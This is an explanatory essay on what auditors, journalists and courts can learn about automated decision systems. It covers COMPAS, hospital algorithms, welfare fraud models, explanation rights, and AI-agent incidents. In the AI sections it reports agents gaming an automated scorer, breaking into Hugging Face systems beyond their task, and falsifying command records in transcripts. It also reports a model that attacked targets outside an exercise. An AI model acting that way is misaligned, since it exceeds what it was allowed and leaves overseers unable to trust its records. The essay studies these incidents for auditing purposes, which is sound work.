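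AuditBench contains evidence that the way a model acquires a fault affects how easy the fault is to find. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models that had learned their fault from documents and had the milder concealment training, and in 82.6% with the stricter version. For models that had learned from conversations, the tool's advantage was modest, and it largely disappeared when they also had the stricter training. The documents describe the fault in words, so the model may be able to repeat the description, but a fault that emerges by accident during training usually comes with no description. Models that learned from conversations are therefore probably the better guide to accidental faults, and audits of these models failed more often.

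Planted faults may be unrealistic in other ways. The researchers chose each one in advance, named it and trained it separately. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which simple methods recovered the subject of such training from a model's internal activity. Those methods might not work for a fault that developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned. Natural faults can also be diffuse, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow training affected conduct in unrelated areas. The model that learned to please reward models is more realistic in this respect, because its behaviour spread beyond what the researchers had trained.

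Researchers have traced at least one natural fault, which is that language models sometimes invent facts, such as the sport played by a person they have no information about. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about a famous athlete with prompts about an unknown name. They found that Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers could choose the right prompts to compare because they already knew that models invent facts, and the same technique would not have helped them discover the fault.

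Auditors may not agree on whether a natural behaviour is a fault. In simulated cybersecurity exercises that did not specify whether internet access was allowed, AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In its chain of thought, Astra often considered what the exercise allowed. It also often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If it attacked only because it had recognised the simulation, the runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. AISI had to run further experiments because reading Astra's reasoning did not settle whether recognising the simulation had influenced the attacks.

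## Investigations of real systems and what the investigators could see

AuditBench tests auditors on deliberately planted faults, so each guess can be checked against a known answer. Investigators of a system already in use have no known answers to check against, and they must work with whatever they can obtain, which has ranged from public court records to a complete model.

### COMPAS scores and arrest records

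In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS without seeing its formula. The company Northpointe calculated the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed the basics of the formula, which includes education and employment, but kept the specific calculations proprietary, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the formula came from data and how much its designers chose.

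ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters compared people's COMPAS scores with their later arrests. They chose Broward County, Florida, because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and the reporters kept the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They looked up each person's later record by name and date of birth, which produced errors in about 4% of a sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations.

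COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica's reporters treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table covers the black and white defendants they could follow for long enough. Its first row sums their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
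| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who had no new arrest were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that Northpointe disputed the analysis. The company considered the tool fair because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, as the last row shows.

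### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides were describing the same scores, and a small example shows how they could disagree. Suppose a tool rates everyone in two groups of 100 people as either high or low risk. In each group, 60% of the people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend. The tool is equally calibrated, meaning that a rating corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups. But it rates 50 people as high risk in group A and only 25 in group B.

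| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 30 reoffend, 20 do not | 15 reoffend, 10 do not |
| Low rating | 10 reoffend, 40 do not | 15 reoffend, 60 do not |
| High rating, among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Low rating, among those who reoffend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

People in group A who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to have a high rating, even though a high rating means the same thing in both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the connection as an equation. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of its high ratings that prove correct, then

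false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high rating, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who get a low one. In group A, 40% of people reoffend, 60% of high ratings are correct, and the false negative rate is 25%, so the false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 0.33. If two groups have the same share of correct high ratings but different reoffending rates, at least one of the error rates must differ between them, unless every high rating is correct.

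A court could make the false positive rates equal by treating about 17 people with low ratings in group B as high-risk. Of the people treated as high-risk, about 44% in group B would then reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. Someone who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge reading a score needs to know how likely a person with that score is to reoffend. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and defend that choice, before saying whether the tool passed.

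The conflict arises from different rates of reoffending, which are measured here by arrests. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who behave the same way will be arrested at different rates, and comparing scores with arrests cannot correct for that.

### Checking ProPublica's work

ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could examine its analysis more closely than anyone outside Northpointe could examine the formula. An online statistics lesson, *Predicting Crime*, replicates the analysis using the file of 7,214 defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examines a little-studied question, how a widely used risk tool scores Hispanic defendants.

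Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica had dropped people without a full two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake did not affect the error rates by race, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among those who did not. The last row of ProPublica's table combines both groups, so its figures of 63% and 59% are too high.

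A harder dispute is over what drives the scores. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, previous crimes and later conduct. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used the public data to infer parts of the formula. It argues that the score depends on age in a more complicated way than the developer had stated, and that the score does not necessarily depend on race once this is taken into account. ProPublica had sorted defendants into only three age bands, so differences in age within a band could have looked like an effect of race.

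That reconstruction, too, is inferred from outputs, and only access to the formula could show whether it is correct. *The Age of Secrecy* also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. An auditor who had the correct formula would still need the inputs used on the day of scoring to find such mistakes.

### A health score that predicted spending

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access when they studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) used one hospital's records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients. The researchers had the insurance data that went into the algorithm, its scores, and each patient's later costs and illnesses. They also knew that the algorithm's target was the patient's medical spending in the following year.

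Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the cause.

The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with two outcomes, spending and health. The scores predicted spending about equally well for black and white patients, so an auditor who had only the scores and the costs would have found nothing wrong. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. By correctly predicting lower spending, the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

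Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap, because the researchers changed the target and measured the result.

The developer confirmed the finding on its own national data set of about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. The researchers could not determine exactly why spending differed between equally ill patients, and they had no access to the algorithm's internal weights, but neither limit prevented the repair.

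### An alert for sepsis

Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, offered them a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression, one of the easier kinds to interpret, and was trained on about 405,000 patient encounters. Many hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published much about how well it worked.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it was already calculating scores (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). They compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model identified 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. It gave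 alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and had not done the tuning that a hospital needs before using the model. Tuning can move the threshold, but that cannot raise the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The company also said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and inputs. If so, the hospitals lacked evidence about the model's performance more than access to its calculation.

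In a later Michigan study, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model may have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as their orders for tests and treatment. Those signs predict the diagnosis well but are of little use as an early warning.

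The overall AUCs in the two Michigan studies were also very different, which can happen because an AUC depends on which predictions the researchers count and how they define a case of sepsis.

Epic has since released a second version. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that the new version relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and was meant to be trained on each hospital's own data. Local training may well improve the predictions, but hospitals using the same product then have different models, so a good result at one hospital is only weak evidence about another. Small hospitals may have too few cases to test their own versions well. If a hospital has 50 cases of sepsis and the model detects 30 of them, the true detection rate could be about 14 percentage points higher or lower than the measured 60%.

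### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model until 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for possible fraud investigations. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, eventually obtained the model, its code and its training data, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective judgements of recipients. Its training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations.

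Because the journalists had the model itself, they could run tests that ProPublica could not. They created imaginary recipients, changed one characteristic at a time and ran the model again. Women scored higher than otherwise identical men, and people who spoke poor Dutch scored higher than fluent speakers. The journalists could also inspect the training examples and see how unevenly they covered different kinds of people.

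They still could not establish how many people the city had investigated without good reason. The files recorded outcomes only for people the city had chosen to investigate, and even complete access to the model could not reveal what investigating everyone else would have found. An honest mistake on a form could also count as a violation. Rotterdam had suspended the system after its own auditors criticised it, and the city's decision to hand over the model made the investigation possible.

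Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, flagged new welfare applications for investigation. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city used only 15 inputs and left out nationality and gender. It chose a model in which a readable curve shows the effect of each input, similar to Caruana's model for pneumonia. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

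The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers changed how much each training example counted, and this bias largely disappeared in tests. When the city then tried it on almost 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, without finding problems more reliably than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it.

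The exact pattern of bias in the pilot is somewhat uncertain, because few people in any one group were wrongly flagged. There is stronger evidence that the overall results were disappointing. The journalists could follow each stage because Amsterdam gave them unusual access to the model's development and results. Rotterdam's model became open to this kind of scrutiny only after years of use, whereas Amsterdam found the faults in its own model before making it part of the ordinary application process.

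### A medical student's copy of Thalamus Cortex

Chad Markey had no access to the model he suspected of harming him, so he built a substitute. As a student at an elite US medical school, he had applied to 82 residency programmes, which train new doctors in hospitals. He received rejections while similar candidates got interviews. His application gave "personal reasons" for several leaves of absence he had taken to be treated for a life-threatening illness. He suspected that Thalamus Cortex, software that programmes use to review applications, had marked him down for this.

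WIRED first reported the case in 2026. *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye that Mondaq republished, describes what he did. He requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. He also used AI coding assistants to write a program based on the company's patents, and tested it on 6,000 invented applicants. The program strongly favoured applications that described a leave in accurate medical terms over those that gave "personal reasons".

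This is evidence that software built from the patents could penalise people for keeping an illness private, but it is much weaker evidence that Cortex does. A patent describes a design in general terms but omits a product's trained weights and current settings, so Markey and his coding assistants had to fill in what was missing. Different versions of the same design may rank the same applicant differently, as the two lending models do. Tests on invented applicants show how Markey's program behaves, but finding out whether Cortex behaves the same way would require outputs from Cortex.

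Thalamus denied that it had algorithmically scored or ranked any applicant in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Futurism. Only five of Markey's 82 programmes confirmed to WIRED that they were not using Cortex, but the other 77 may not have been using it either. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the programmes used Cortex, whether Cortex treated leaves of absence as his program did, or whether it had anything to do with his rejections. Kelley Drye goes too far in concluding that Cortex detected the record of his perseverance and disqualified him for it.

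The company's descriptions of its product are not entirely clear either. On its website, Thalamus promises "No automatic filtering, selection or rejection". On the same page, it lists grade normalisation in Cortex, which makes grades from different medical schools comparable, as a use of AI, but also says that Cortex has no AI features currently in use. Elsewhere, Thalamus describes a language model in Cortex that reads personal statements and gives a badge to applicants interested in an academic career. The badge may influence someone who has thousands of applications to read, even though it is not a ranking. An outsider would need to know which features each programme had switched on during the cycle.

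There is better evidence of other faults in Cortex itself, though these involve grades, not leaves of absence. Doctors at a national meeting noticed that applicants' grades changed on screen in Cortex. The chief executive told WIRED that this happened when users clicked too fast. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* also acknowledges that the company's software read numerous transcripts with low accuracy. It says that the company did not display those grades and told users to look at the originals.

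The direct test would be to submit pairs of applications that differ only in how they describe a leave, using the version of Cortex from that cycle. Real records can also reveal effects that no copy could. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford study of Pymetrics, a company whose assessment games employers use to screen job applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game scores and reuses them for up to 330 days, so several employers may be relying on the same result. The court dispute over Workday's hiring software also depends partly on what applicants can find out about a supplier's system.

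### What written records revealed about the motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine of its researchers.

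Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had repeated OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, some had found a way to produce correct final answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. They were wrong, as OpenAI does not appear to have implemented such a check. These agents already had a way to get the answers, but an auditor who saw only what they did next might have assumed that they were still trying to get them. Their written reasoning contained the false belief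 that explains their actions.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and compared the agents' stated reasons with their actions. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, so the same explanation appeared in many separate records, and the investigators did not have to rely on any single chain of thought. These records were not fully independent, since the agents were mostly copies of one model and read each other's messages. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also mentions other motives, including a search for solutions to particular tasks.

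The chains of thought also indicate that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. This makes it harder to argue that the others could not have recognised a problem.

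### How far the investigators could trust the records

The agents had tried to alter the records that the investigators later relied on. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully edited a transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out, because a successful forgery might leave no trace. They reasoned that they would probably have first seen some attempts that were more skilful than these tests but still detectable.

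To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week. That is good coverage for establishing a common motive, but a rare one might appear only in the missing part.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read all the material in the time available. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" (*After OpenAI’s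 bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

This matters most for the finding that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer, because an analyst inclined to charitable readings would miss the cases that count against it. One of the AI analysts described an agent's misleading message without making clear that it was deceptive. A second, asked to review the same episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident that they would have detected one. A second analysis by an unrelated model and a human reading of randomly chosen transcripts would have been useful checks.

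The logs contain even less about where the motives came from. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not repeat the test with changes, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks or telling them plainly that nobody would check their methods. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained the model.

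OpenAI set the investigation's dates and its seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July. Agents had already been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. Some commenters argued that a report produced on these terms should not be called independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice and had supplied more data when they found gaps.

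Before the report came out, METR had called for investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Investigators could then change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour returned, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with illness.

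## What courts and regulators have demanded, and what they received

Most of those investigators saw only what an operator agreed to show them or what an open-records law covered. A court can order a party to hand over evidence, and a regulator can punish one that refuses. Court and regulatory records show best what people can find out about a decision when they have a legal right to ask.

### The bar chart in Eric Loomis's file

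Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on three kinds of reoffending risk. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

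Loomis appealed. A defendant in Wisconsin has a right to be sentenced on accurate information and to check it, and he argued that he could not check a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, with an opinion by Justice Bradley (2016).

The court stressed that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct a wrong answer and point to other facts that made the score look too high.

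That is a useful but limited safeguard against mistakes in the inputs. Suppose the true number of arrests had been 6. Loomis could have proved it from public records, but without the formula he could not have shown whether the correction lowered his risk from high to medium or made no difference. He also had no way to question the formula's weights.

No one in the courtroom knew exactly how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Because the formula was secret, the court could not say which account was correct. It approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women because they reoffend at different rates.

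The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was also mixed. A New York study found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same service found it reliable, but its scale for violence fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and still had not tested it on the state's own population four years later.

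### Why the sentence stood

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence mainly because the trial judge said at a later hearing that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

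The judge's statement is a counterfactual explanation of his decision. Nobody can test it the way an auditor would test a model, and he may sincerely misremember how much three high bars affected him. The other reasons for the sentence were substantial, so he may well have been right. But the defence had to take his word about his reasoning, as well as Northpointe's word about its formula.

For later cases, Bradley set limits. Courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS assessment must also warn them that:

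- the developer has kept the weighting secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- it was developed for the prison service, not for sentencing.

A judge can see from these warnings that she should be careful, but not how careful. She learns that a score may be too high for minority defendants, but not by how much, or whether it is too high for the man in front of her. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool.

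The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The Wisconsin ruling allows a judge to use a secret score as a supporting reason for a sentence only if the judge can justify the sentence without it. People sometimes claim that the ruling establishes more than this.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman whom the courts call CK had a smaller loss and a stronger right to an explanation. A mobile phone company refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK asked for it.

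The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what followed:

1. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its decision. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had.
2. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency. It had told CK little about the method except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".
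3. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the agency had done enough, although it had provided nothing further.
4. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose, and in February 2022 it referred the legal questions to the EU's highest court.

The expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also recommended disclosing other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

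CK's case showed why explanations need to be verified. According to the Vienna court, the information the agency had sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. The assessment that lost her the contract had reached the opposite result. An explanation can be easy to understand and still describe the wrong calculation, and CK could tell only because the two results contradicted each other. If the agency had sent her a false account that ended in a refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

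### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

The EU court ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that requirement by itself. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

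Formulas can still be useful explanations under the ruling. A lender that adds half the income index to half the postcode index could probably explain its decisions best by stating that formula.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company can work this out by changing the model's inputs and comparing the outputs, so it could meet the standard without knowing which patterns its model had learned.

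If the Vienna court finds that the agency's equal-weighting result differed from the real one, the agency also has to explain why. This follows from the words "actually applied", which are probably the most valuable part of the ruling for an auditor, because they require an account of the decision to be true as well as clear.

Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the court held that EU law does not permit such a blanket rule. But CK is not automatically entitled to the secret material. The company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much she may see. De Laat and others had recommended a similar arrangement. It works only if the overseer has the time and skill to check what it receives. In CK's case, the city of Vienna had accepted an explanation that a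 federal court had already found inadequate.

More than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the EU court's answer, longer than most people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month. The case still was not over, because the EU court interprets the law and leaves the Vienna court to apply it.

### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

CK's case was on hold for part of that time while the EU court decided another case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Credit agencies could avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by saying that they only calculated a number and that the bank or phone company made the decision. The bank, in turn, could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the number.

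The court closed this gap in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with someone. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the company that has the formula. The ruling leaves uncertain how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. The rule may not cover a decision by a loan officer who reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the score, and the applicant cannot see how often the officer disagrees.

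### Three European rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws cover some decisions that the GDPR does not. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies to loans, and Article 86 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most tools for assessing creditworthiness or filtering job applications.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision made solely by automated means that significantly affects the person | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a high-risk system's output that significantly affects the person, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
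| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which can be the credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What the person gets | The procedure and principles actually applied, and a right to contest the decision | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a right to have a person review it | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
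| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Open to dispute before December 2027 |

The directive is the most useful of the three to a refused borrower. It applies whenever automated processing is involved, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer approve each result. The borrower can also ask for a review without first proving that something went wrong. But she depends on her country to put the directive into national law, and countries are often late.

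Lawyers can argue about whether Article 86 already applies. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the other two laws. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly in fields other than credit, for decisions that a person makes with a system's help.

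### What a refused applicant could contest

Huang and Grote offer a good test of these rights by asking what a person needs to know to contest a decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactual explanations for this purpose in 2017, and the EU court suggested something similar in CK's case. But Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and that the information a person needs is often too complex for a counterfactual or outside what one can contain.

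In the lending example, suppose the refused applicant's postcode index is really 1, but the lender recorded it as 0. Her correct score is 1.5, which would have got her the loan. The lender tells her that an income index of 3 would have reversed the decision. This is true of the model but gives no hint of the mistake. To find the mistake, she needs to see the data the lender used. The GDPR entitles her to a copy, and the EU court treated that as a separate right from the right to an explanation.

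If the computer used an outdated formula, a counterfactual calculated with the same formula will be consistent with the error. The duty to explain the procedure actually applied helps here if the lender has noticed the mistake or somebody checks.

Counterfactuals work best against a forbidden factor such as an address, if the lender discloses the one that reveals it.

The three rights give an applicant little help if she objects to the model as a whole. She may suspect that it predicts profit when it should predict repayment, or that it wrongly refuses people like her twice as often as others, but her own file contains no evidence of either. Huang and Grote treat such objections as matters of justification, where developers and institutions carry the burden of proof and experts do the checking. An individual who contests a decision, however, has to find the error herself. This division is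 sensible, but it means that a right to an explanation cannot replace an audit. Patients could have received accurate explanations from the health algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied without learning that it predicted their spending rather than their illness.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give the specific, principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if new leadership at the bureau withdrew the circular.

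The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These averages are baselines, like those in feature attribution, and they can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

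If an applicant scores 1 on both indices, the half-and-half model gives her 0.5 points for income and 0.5 for postcode. The lender requires 1.5 points, so it refuses her. The averages below are invented.

| | Income points | Postcode points |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average among those who just passed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average among all applicants | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The applicant falls short only on income when compared with people who just passed, but she falls furthest short on postcode when compared with all applicants. The lender could give either income or postcode as the main reason and still follow the commentary.

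Under the commentary, a lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may list "length of residence" without stating that it was too short. Unlike CK, American applicants get an answer quickly and without going to court, but it may be only a few words long.

### The bias tests that Workday did not have to disclose

Job applicants in the United States have no general right to be told why they were rejected, so those who suspect discrimination usually have to sue to find out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants claim that the company's screening software is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over forty. They asked for Workday's own tests for bias, which are the best possible evidence.

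They did not get it, because Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found in an order of 29 May 2026 that the bias-testing data was covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for running the business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. It had also said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the judge ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

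A company can therefore advertise that it tests its product while keeping the results from people who say the product harmed them. A reasonable argument for the privilege is that, without it, a company might decide it was safer not to test at all. But the privilege also encourages companies to move testing into the legal department, which Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend doing.

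The applicants could in principle run their own tests. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. That data may not include people's group membership. The applicants had asked for this information about the people in the data used to evaluate bias, and Workday replied that "no such data exists". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that statement in an earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Without that information, the applicants cannot compare rejection rates by race.

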